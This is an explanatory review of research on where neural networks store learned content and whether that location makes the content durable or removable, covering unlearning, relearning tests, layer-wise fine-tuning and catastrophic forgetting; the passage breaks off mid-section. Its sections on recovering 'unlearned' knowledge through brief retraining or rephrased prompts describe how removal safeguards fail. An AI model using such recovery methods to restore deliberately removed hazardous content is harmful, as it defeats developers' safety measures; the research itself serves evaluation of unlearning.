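# Does the place where a neural network stores what it has learned decide how removable or durable it is?

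## Where a network can store something, and how persistence is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and changes the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. A trained network has no separate database, so everything it has learned from the examples depends on the values of its weights. This includes facts such as the capital of Mongolia, skills such as telling cats from dogs, and habits such as declining certain requests.

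These weights sit in layers, which process the input one after another, and each layer contains different kinds of components. Researchers in several fields have asked whether the position of stored content affects how long it lasts when training continues. The question matters to developers who want a model to keep its old skills while it learns a new task, and to those who must permanently delete private data or instructions for making weapons. If position decided durability, both groups could work on only a small part of the network. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers define position and measure durability in different ways.

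### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write one step as

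X(ℓ+1) = X(ℓ) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where X(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention component and M(ℓ) is the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer). The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Lower layers are those near the input, upper layers those near the output.

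Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", it can carry information from the position of "Tower" to the position of the last word, where the model has to produce a continuation. The MLP treats each position separately. It has two weight matrices: the rows of the first are keys, written kᵢ, and the rows of the second are value vectors, written vᵢ. For an input vector x,

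MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The product x · kᵢ is large when the input resembles the key, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. So mᵢ measures how well the input matches key i. If an input matches key 7 with strength 2, key 90 with strength 0.5 and no other key, the MLP adds 2v₇ + 0.5v₉₀ to the residual stream.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, act as stores of key-value pairs. They examined a model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. They chose 160 keys at random, collected the training texts that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in those texts. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns mostly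 concerned wording in layers 1 to 9, such as texts ending in "substitutes", and more often concerned meaning in layers 10 to 16, such as texts about television shows.

The value vectors were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value vector's most favoured token was the next word of its key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of the pairs, and in the lower layers the link almost vanished. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues later found that single value vectors often raise the probability of a recognizable group of related words (*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, 2022). Ye, Suzuki and colleagues applied the key-value account to newer models, whose MLPs have an extra gating matrix, and found their value vectors about as interpretable as features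 extracted with a separately trained network (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

A fact can be the joint effect of many rows in several layers rather than having a row of its own, so its location is much less precise than the address of a file on a disk. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value vector in the layer.

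### Four meanings of location

Most coarsely, a location is a depth in the network: the lower, middle or upper layers. It can also be a component with a particular function. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lookup layers from extraction components. Lookup layers are MLPs that add a subject's attributes to the residual stream, such as the sport for an athlete's name. Extraction components are later attention heads and MLPs that turn such an attribute into an answer.

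The exact weights are an even finer location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, take the single value vector as their unit. They use "localization" to mean any attempt to identify the components responsible for a piece of knowledge or a behaviour.

Other researchers look for content in directions in a network's representation, the vectors it computes while processing an input. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) took the vectors for questions that name a concept, subtracted the vectors for the same questions with the name removed, and compared the differences. The differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter in all ten language models they examined, but not for fictitious authors who could not have appeared in any model's training data.

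A result about one kind of location may not hold for another. The residual stream carries each layer's additions forward, so a direction readable at layer 20 may come from value vectors in layer 5. If so, editing layer 20's weights would leave the source in place. Evidence that the upper layers matter also does not identify a handful of value vectors among thousands.

A component can also matter for an answer without storing it. Causal tracing and related methods find the parts of a network on which an answer depends by corrupting or restoring internal states and observing the output. These parts include components that extract a fact stored in an earlier layer. Showing that a layer matters for the output therefore doesn't show that changing it would remove the content permanently. To test that, an experimenter has to change the layer and then try to recover the content.

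### Three kinds of pressure

Stored content can be lost during ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller or narrower dataset. Here the dataset is unrelated to the stored content, so any loss is a side effect. In deliberate unlearning, developers try to remove chosen content (the forget set) while keeping everything else (the retain set). An attacker, or a researcher testing the removal, may then retrain the model to bring the content back.

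Success against one of these pressures does not reliably predict success against the others. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a controlled case in which a model learned to complete a known prefix with a secret, and researchers then edited its weights to stop it from doing so. Fifty steps of training on background text that did not contain the secret failed to restore it, and its probability stayed below 0.0026. Training on the secret itself raised the probability above 0.9 within one to three steps, whichever component the researchers had edited. The background-text test alone would therefore have made the removal look durable. However, training on a secret also teaches it to a model that never held it, so the quick return does not by itself prove that the edit left anything behind.

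### Suppression and erasure

Suppression keeps content out of a model's outputs while the weights still hold it, whereas erasure removes it from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure strictly. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data reflected this. If unlearning erases the founding year, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y (here, the year) is zero, or I(U(θ), Y) = 0. Nobody can check this directly on a large model.

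A different standard compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match such a model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that the retrained model may answer some forget-set questions correctly because it generalizes from the remaining data, so an unlearned model can match it without failing every question. They also distinguish removing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole concept. For a concept, the reference model must have seen no instance of it, including instances missing from the forget set.

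Hong and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to two language models of about 7 billion weights each, then restored the original parts five layers at a time. Restoring the value vectors recovered almost nothing, scoring less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the original outputs. Restoring the match strengths mᵢ in only the last two or three layers raised the score to at least 0.8. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge by changing how strongly the model used its value vectors, and had left the vectors themselves much as they were. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a related mechanism, in which some neurons acquire new knowledge that keeps the old from showing.

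A model that declines every question on a topic scores the same as one that has lost the topic, so outputs alone cannot distinguish the two. Rephrasing the questions reveals some of the models that still have the knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), an unlearned model supplied the forgotten keyword about 90% of the time when the researchers provided the surrounding template. Results also depend on how answers are scored. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked an unlearned model with an optimized prompt and measured 53.9% accuracy on a biology test when they scored the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

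Researchers can look past a model's outputs by training a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some information can be read from a layer's activations. In the experiment with the secret, a probe still worked perfectly on the edited model after its outputs had changed. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on models treated with one common unlearning method, even though cleverly written prompts still extract the content. A probe's success also has to be compared with a control. In tests by Ye and colleagues, probes for properties of a text reached about 80% accuracy on a transformer with random weights, against 83% on a trained one, presumably because much of the answer can be read from the text itself.

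The relearning test bears most directly on durability. Researchers retrain the unlearned model briefly and measure how much of the removed content returns, and how fast. Deeb and Roger choose facts that cannot be guessed from one another, divide them into two groups, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) likewise requires that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. If the facts left out of retraining come back, the weights must have held them. If they do not, the weights may still hold them, because a model might suppress each fact in a separate place, so that restoring some facts would leave the others suppressed.

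### Reading a recovery figure

In a hypothetical test with four choices per question, guessing scores 25%. A model scores 80% before unlearning, 30% after it, and 70% after brief retraining on related material. The recovery may mean that the content survived unlearning, or that the retraining taught the answers afresh or taught the model to exploit clues in how the questions are written. Giving the same retraining to a never-trained control, a comparable model that never saw the forget set, helps separate these explanations. If the control reaches 68%, the retraining accounts for nearly the whole score, and the 70% is hardly evidence of surviving content. If the control reaches only 32%, surviving content could explain the 38-point gap.

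A control model that never learned the tested facts can still improve on questions about them after retraining. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a small language model released before the TOFU benchmark of fictitious authors existed, and fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person should not help with another. Deeb and Roger got a cleaner result with randomly generated birthdays, where a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same kind of retraining.

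The same scores also give different "recovery rates" depending on the denominator. The last two rows below each use one more invented number: the original model scores 84% after the same retraining, and the never-trained control scores 60%.

| What the recovery rate compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with original score | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |
| Points regained with points lost | (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) | 80% |
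| Final with original score, both above chance | (70 − 25) / (80 − 25) | 82% |
| Final score with the original model's score after the same retraining | 70 / 84 | 83% |
| Final with original score, both above the retrained control | (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) | 50% |

Deeb and Roger measure recovery against the retrained original model. With a ratio of raw scores, a fully erased model that gets 25% by guessing would still show a "recovery" of 31% if the original model scored 80%. Because papers calculate recovery differently, a figure of 80% from one and 50% from another may describe the same model.

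Relearning speed can also mislead when it is the only measure. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) worked with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch, and trained ten control networks without one of the classes. They then trained the controls and the unlearned networks on five images of that class and counted the passes through those images until accuracy on the class reached 90%. Seven of the ten controls reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. Networks treated with one unlearning method needed 25 to 35, which suggests they had kept some of what they had learned about the class. Networks treated with another needed only 4 or 5, but by then their accuracy on all the other classes was zero. A network that assigned every image to the forgotten class would produce the same result, so the fast relearning is little evidence of what the weights had kept.

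For large language models, a true never-trained control is usually too expensive, because it means repeating the original training without the chosen content. Peleg and colleagues, like many others, use fictitious facts instead. Experimenters have to add these facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts added this way can be easier to remove. Their recovery rate was above 88% for facts from the original training, but below 35% for random birthdays added by fine-tuning under two of three unlearning methods. The best-controlled experiments therefore tend to use the knowledge that least resembles what developers want to remove.

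A fair test of location also has to hold other factors constant. An unlearning run that removes more at the start has more to regain, and one that badly damages the model may look durable because the model can no longer learn much. Lee and colleagues therefore compare methods at the point where each has left 95% of the model's general ability intact, and Guo and colleagues give most of the locations they compare the same number of trainable weights. Such controls make it possible to test whether the location of the changed weights predicts how much of the removed content returns when initial removal and damage to other abilities are equal.

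## Which layers adapt when a trained network is given a new task

Fine-tuning can damage stored content only by changing weights, so it helps to know which layers change when a network learns a new task and which of them needed to. Researchers study this with transfer experiments. They train a network on one task, copy some or all of its layers into a second network, and train the second network on a new task with some of the copied layers frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed. Comparing accuracy on the new task across different choices of frozen layers shows which layers had to adapt.

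### Copying the lower layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used this design to measure how general each layer of an image classifier is. A layer is general to the extent that a network can learn it on task A and use it for task B. In the protocol, as described in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), the first n layers of the new network come from the old one, the remaining layers start from random weights, and the new network trains on task B. According to a reviewer for the NIPS conference, the researchers started from an existing classifier, fixed its layers up to different depths, and transferred them between different splits of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

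Networks trained on photographs tend to learn the same features in their first layer, which detect edges and patches of colour. The last layer's features have to be specific to one task, because that layer chooses among the task's classes. Yosinski and colleagues found two reasons why layers transfer badly. Neurons in the upper layers had specialized in the old task, as the researchers expected. Neurons in neighbouring layers had also adapted to each other during training, which they did not expect. Splitting the network between such layers makes the new upper layers hard to optimize.

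Suppose someone copies the lower half of a trained network into a new network, freezes it, and trains the upper half from random weights on the same task. The copied layers' specialization cannot hurt, because the task has not changed. Accuracy may still fall, since the new upper half may never find weights that fit the lower half as well as the old ones did. So when a network, including a language model, gets worse after someone replaces a layer, the layer may have held something the task needs, or its neighbours may have adapted to it.

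Transfer also worked less well the more the two tasks differed. Even so, features from a distant task could be better than random ones.

### Tuning one block at a time

Because the lower layers are general, a common way to fine-tune a network is to keep them fixed and retrain only the last few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that this fails for some kinds of change. They trained image classifiers on a large dataset and then fine-tuned them on a small one that differed in some way. In one case, the large dataset was the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes, and the small dataset was 1,000 corrupted ones. Each time, they updated one block of neighbouring layers, froze the rest, and compared the result with tuning every layer.

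| Dataset | What changes | No tuning | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Image corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Image corruption | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | New subtypes within each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Labels reversed | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
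| Waterbirds | A misleading correlation disappears | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | A misleading correlation disappears | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Tuning only the first block worked best for corrupted images. A middle block was best for new subtypes, such as unfamiliar vegetables in the class "vegetables". The last layer was best when the link between image and label changed, as in CIFAR-Flip, where label 0 becomes 9, label 1 becomes 8, and so on. The advantage over tuning all layers ranges from 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip to 0.4 on Living-17, which is less than the standard error for tuning all layers (0.7 points).

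An image transformer gave similar results. On medical images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies, tuning only the embedding layer at the input reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning all layers. On satellite photographs from different regions, tuning the last three layers reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning all layers and 36.0% for tuning only the embedding layer.

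A two-layer network helps to explain why the kind of change matters. Its output is

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

where the matrix B is the first layer, the vector v is the last layer, and φ turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A but leaves the correct answers alone. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx. Tuning v alone can fail, since the frozen first layer may ignore a direction in which the corrupted inputs now vary.

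Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv solves the new task. Tuning B alone can fail. If all the entries of v are positive, the output is never negative, so no choice of B solves the task when t = −1.

Lee, Chen and colleagues also proved that tuning more layers than necessary can do harm. They left out φ, which makes the network linear, and showed that for some combinations of old data, new data and sample size, tuning the first layer alone almost certainly reaches zero error on the new task, while tuning both layers leaves some error at every point in training. The harm arises when the new data contain directions that the old data lacked. The last layer changes to fit them and then no longer matches the first layer in directions that the small sample does not cover.

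An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The network f = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) has first-layer weights b₁ and b₂ and a second-layer weight v. In its original training, x₂ was always zero, and the weights ended at v = 3, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so the network outputs 3x₁. It now has to learn from a single new example, with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and the correct answer 20. If only the first layer learns, b₂ rises to 20/3, and the answer for an old input with x₁ = 1 is still 3. If both layers learn, in very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₂² at its starting value of 9, and training ends at v = 5 and b₂ = 4. The network then gets the new example right, because 5 × 4 = 20, but its answer for the old input has changed from 3 to 5.

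The theorem shows only that such cases exist. How often they matter in practice depends on the amount of data. On CIFAR-C, the advantage of tuning the first block shrank as the number of corrupted training images grew. The difference was larger in an experiment without labels, where the researchers adapted a classifier to corrupted ImageNet images one at a time by pushing it toward confident predictions. Accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation, 49.0% when only the first block could change, and 1.8% when all layers could.

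The changes in these experiments came from nature or the dataset's designers, and the researchers inferred which part of the network was out of date. To test the inference, they added noise to one chosen block of a CIFAR-10 classifier and then tuned one block at a time. With noise in the first block, tuning that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning the whole network and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. But with noise in the last layer, tuning the block below it worked as well (92.0%) as tuning the last layer itself (91.8%). A change in one layer can compensate for a fault in another, so the best layer to tune is not always the damaged one.

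Lee, Chen and colleagues also looked for a way to choose layers without trying each block. Their most successful method compares the size of a layer's gradient g, which is the direction and strength of the change that training calls for, with the size of its weights θ:

relative gradient norm = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

Layers with a larger ratio then learn faster. This method matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table. On CIFAR-Flip, though, it reached 87.7%, well short of the 93.8% from tuning the best block alone. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to whether a layer needs to change.

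### How far each layer moves in a language model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers, usually to teach a model that only continues text to follow instructions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They chose these two families because the developers had published versions tuned only by supervised fine-tuning.

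The researchers gave both versions of a model the same texts. At each layer, they measured how similar each text's representation was to every other text's, then compared the two sets of similarities using centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when the sets match. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo2 model, alignment stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average representation also barely moved through most of the network, then shifted sharply in the last five layers.

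This does not show which layers' weights changed, because the residual stream also carries changes from lower layers upward. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on a separate dataset and measured how far the weights moved. In the 13-billion-weight OLMo2 model, the change grew from about 0.05 in the lower layers to over 0.10 in the last. However, they summed the change over only the attention matrices, leaving out the MLPs, which hold most of the weights.

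In a much larger experiment, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) also found that weight changes grew toward the output. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, they trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion weights, using ten datasets, and evaluated them on 12 benchmarks. The change in a layer correlated most strongly with the overall gain in accuracy about 60% of the way up the network. The upper layers changed more, but their changes correlated less with how much a model improved.

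That is a correlation across finished models. All layers of a model change together in one training run, and a dataset that suits a model could both raise its accuracy and alter its middle layers without the altered layers causing the higher accuracy. Testing whether the task needs the middle layers to change requires an experiment that controls which layers can change.

### Training or restoring part of a language model

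Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of training only some layers with LoRA, a widely used method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They divided each model into five equal segments and added matrices to only some of them, keeping the total number of trainable weights nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 model scored 37.5% when only the second segment from the input was trained, against 28% for standard LoRA in all layers. The best choice was the three middle segments for the 13-billion-weight model (30% against 27%) and the second and third segments for the 32-billion-weight model (32% against 29%). Training only the first or last segment did worse than standard LoRA. The 13-billion-weight model scored 22% with only the first segment trained, and the smallest model scored 13.5% with only the last,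 against 19% for standard LoRA.

The gain of 9.5 points is the largest of these, and the best segments differ from model to model, so part of each advantage may come from choosing the best of several settings. The 32-billion-weight model also scored below the 7-billion-weight one, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on how the researchers trained and tested the models. The general pattern, with accuracy highest for the middle segments, was more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues divided the 13-billion-weight model into ten segments and used a test about toxic language, accuracy rose from 45.0% for the lowest segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the highest.

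Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiaBlo*, ran a similar test on Llama3-8B, a model with 32 layers. Their method trains only certain square blocks within each weight matrix. They applied it to eight neighbouring layers at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Layers that could change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

In a separate comparison, the method reached 67.68% when all layers could change. The four groups contain the same number of weights, so their size does not explain the decline. One likely reason is that a change in a lower layer can affect every later step of the computation, and few steps remain after a change near the output.

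In both experiments, training only the uppermost layers achieved little, even though those layers change the most in ordinary fine-tuning. The lowest layers were a poor choice in OLMo2 but the best in Llama3-8B. This difference may come partly from where the researchers drew the boundaries, since the lowest quarter of a network includes some of the second fifth. The Llama3-8B result also fits poorly with the correlation that Harada and colleagues found. A point 60% of the way up a 32-layer model is at about layer 19, in a group that reached only 40.47%. Harada and colleagues averaged over many models and benchmarks, so their result may not hold for one model and one kind of problem, which makes it an unreliable guide to which layers to train.

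Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, took the opposite approach. They fine-tuned all of LLaMA-3-8B to answer factual questions without looking anything up, then restored four layers at a time to their original values. They repeated this for five training sets, sorted by how often the original model could already complete the facts in them. The table gives accuracy on questions not in the training data.

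| Layers returned to old values | Facts known 0% of the time | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 58.0% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
| 0–3 | 9.8% | 21.6% | 53.8% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 12–15 | 55.6% | 58.0% | 59.4% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| 28–31 | 57.6% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 50.8% | 47.3% |

Returning layers 0 to 3 ruined four of the five models. Returning layers 28 to 31 hurt three of them, one badly, and slightly improved the one trained on unknown facts. Returning any group of four layers between 4 and 27 mostly had a negligible effect.

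The experiment does not support the conclusion that the facts are stored in layers 0 to 3. The restored weights are the original model's own, and that model could answer many of these questions, so putting them back cannot have deleted its knowledge. More likely, the other 28 layers had adapted to the new lower layers and no longer worked with the old ones, a problem Yosinski and colleagues had also found when they cut networks apart.

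The good results from training the middle layers may also be compatible with the negligible effect of restoring them, because the two experiments test different things. Training one segment shows whether changes there are sufficient for the task, while restoring one segment shows whether they are necessary once all the other layers have changed too. If changes in any of several groups of layers are sufficient, changes in any particular group may be unnecessary. The tasks also differ, and solving mathematics problems in several steps may require different changes from recalling a fact in a fixed format.

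### Movement, need and damage

Many of the apparent conflicts come from failing to distinguish how far a layer's weights move, how much the new task requires them to move, and how much old content the movement destroys. These quantities differ even in the tiny network described above. When both of its layers learned, b₂ moved by 4 and v by only 2. The task required b₂ to move, because with b₂ at zero no value of v could produce the answer 20, but it did not require v to move. Yet the movement of v caused the entire change in the old answer, from 3 to 5.

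Many of the weight changes in large models are also unnecessary. Ye, Yang and colleagues ranked the weights of each fine-tuned model by how much they had changed relative to their original size, then restored the top 20% to their original values. These weights accounted for over 90% of the total relative change. With 1,920 training facts, restoring them raised accuracy on new questions about the same topics in all five models, most of all in the one trained on facts it had not known (from 45.0% to 54.8%). With 240 training facts, accuracy rose in four models but fell from 54.0% to 46.5% in the one trained on the best-known facts. Relative change is an imperfect measure because it is largest for weights that started near zero, which may matter little. Restoring 60% of the weights brought accuracy below 4% in every model.

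Gurses and colleagues found something similar with another method. They fully fine-tuned Llama3-8B on GSM8K, then kept a random 1/64 of the individual weight changes, scaled them, and discarded the rest. The model still scored 64.05%. It scored only 24.08% when they kept the same share as whole rows of the weight matrices, so it matters which changes are kept as well as how many.

The studies differ in which of the quantities they measure layer by layer:

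| Study | Movement | Need | Damage to old content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | No | Yes, by freezing copied layers | No |
| Lee, Chen and colleagues | Only the pull on each layer | Yes, by tuning one block | Only in a theorem |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by training some segments | Yes, in one model |
| Harada and colleagues | Yes | Only as a correlation | No |
| Gurses and colleagues | No | Yes, by training one group | No |
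| Ye, Yang and colleagues | Only the share of redundant changes | Yes, by restoring one group | Indirectly, through factual questions |

Damage to stored content is most relevant to how long it lasts, but has the least evidence. Zhao and colleagues think forgetting happens mainly in the upper layers, because those layers change the most. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two sets of instruction-following material. On the first set, the original 13-billion-weight OLMo2 model had a perplexity of 14.53. This rose to 14.70 after standard LoRA in all layers, 14.65 after training only the highest fifth of the layers, 14.61 after training only the lowest fifth, and 14.54 after training only the third and fourth fifths.

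The middle segments did the least harm, as the researchers had predicted. But even the largest increase in perplexity is little more than 1%, and perplexity on such material does not show whether the model has lost any particular fact. The highest and lowest fifths differ by only 0.04, although weights near the output move about twice as far in ordinary fine-tuning as those near the input. On this evidence, how far a layer's weights move is a poor measure of how much old content the layer loses.

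## Which layers forget, and what freezing them protects

To find out which layers lose old content, researchers teach a network a second task and then test it on the first. They call a sharp fall in accuracy on the first task catastrophic forgetting. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) traced this fall to the upper layers of image classifiers. Later work on language models found that freezing the lowest layers preserves old performance, which seems to suggest that forgetting happens in those layers instead.

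### Tracing forgetting to the upper layers

Ramasesh and colleagues trained three types of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) to tell apart five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and then trained them on the other five. The two tasks had separate output layers but shared the layers below, which the researchers grouped into stages.

After the second task, the lower stages produced almost the same representations as before, while the upper stages produced very different ones. A representation can change without becoming less useful, so the researchers tested where the forgetting occurred by resetting some stages to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the highest stages raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the same number of low ones. In a separate run, they froze the lowest stages during the second task, and the network learned that task about as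 well as it did without freezing.

Ye, Yang and colleagues ruined most of their language models by resetting the lowest layers to their old values, probably because the other layers had adapted to the new ones. The image networks avoided this problem because their lower stages had hardly changed and still worked with the old upper stages.

Part of the damage may have come from the second task's output layer, which started from random weights. All three types of network forgot less when the researchers trained only that layer for up to five passes through the data before training the whole network. But the upper stages also changed the most in an experiment with no new output layer. The network sorted CIFAR-100 images into broad categories throughout, and only the examples within each category changed, such as from dolphins to whales for aquatic mammals.

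The networks had also kept more than their answers showed. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the first task's classes from the activations of a network that had since learned the second task:

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Probe on the network after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
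| Probe on a network with random weights | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

The probe recovered between 83% and 96% of the lost accuracy. It relied more on the lower stages than a probe of the same network had before the second task, which fits the other evidence that the upper stages were damaged most.

The result with the random network shows that a large set of activations is not enough by itself. It does not prove that the recovered accuracy came from training on the first task, because features learned from dogs and trucks may also help recognize cats and cars. A network trained only on the second task would be a stricter control.

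Two common remedies for forgetting are elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for the old task, and replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training. The more strongly the researchers applied either remedy, the less the representations changed, especially in the upper stages.

However, a network can retain an earlier task even if its upper layers change. Ramasesh and colleagues rotated the features of the second task's images until they were at right angles to those of the first task's. The last layer's weights then moved far during the second task, but its predictions on the first task stayed the same.

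### Overlap between old and new examples

The frozen-feature model, which Ramasesh and colleagues used to explain forgetting, also explains this exception. It assumes that the second task changes only the last layer. The layers below turn each input x into a fixed list of features g(x), and the output is

f(x) = θ · g(x)

where θ stands for the last layer's weights. Suppose the network takes one training step on a new example x′. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and let L′ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, meaning how strongly the error on x′ pushes the output up or down. The step changes the weights by

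Δθ = −η L′ g(x′)

and therefore changes the output for an old example x by

Δf(x) = Δθ · g(x) = −η L′ [g(x′) · g(x)]

The product in square brackets is the overlap between the two examples' features. The changes from many new examples add up, so the total change is minus the learning rate times the sum, over the new examples, of overlap times loss gradient.

Take an old example with features (1, 0.2), a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 1. The table shows the effect of one step on each of three possible new examples:

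| Features of the new example | Overlap with the old example | Distance the weights move | Size of the change in the old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.03 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 | 0.102 | 0 |

The three steps move the weights almost equally far, but the resulting change in the old output ranges from 0 to 0.098. All three steps change the same layer, so depth cannot explain the difference. Damage also depends on how much the new data overlap with the old.

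Forgetting requires overlap in this model, but overlap alone is not enough. If the new examples are the same as the old ones, overlap is greatest, but the extra training just continues the original task. Forgetting should therefore be worst at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by blending the images and labels of two tasks in different proportions, and the intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

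Similarity in this sense depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network that had learned only to tell deer from dogs forgot less when the second task was also about animals than when it was about vehicles. A network that had learned to tell deer, dogs, ships and trucks apart represented animals and vehicles differently. When it then learned to tell cats from horses, it lost accuracy mostly on the animals.

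Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derived a similar formula for facts in a language model. Under this formula, learning that an invented town is in Greece pushes the model toward "Greece" for a real city, and the push is proportional to the overlap between the model's representations of the two names. They tested this by teaching the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 the countries of 10,000 invented places. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, and two sets were in between.

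| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined names with two parts randomized | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names with one part randomized | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss reached 39 points for recombined names with a million invented places, but stayed between 0 and 4 points for random identifiers at every scale. The model learned all the new facts in each case, so a simple shortage of storage space does not explain the loss.

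Overlap predicts only the order of the losses. The similarity for random identifiers was almost two-thirds of that for recombined names, yet the loss was only a fifth as large. One reason may be that the model's answer changes only when another answer scores higher than the known fact, so a small disturbance often has no visible effect.

### Freezing the lower layers of a language model

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied forgetting using facts about invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The researchers trained a language model from random weights on biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about people from that group. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

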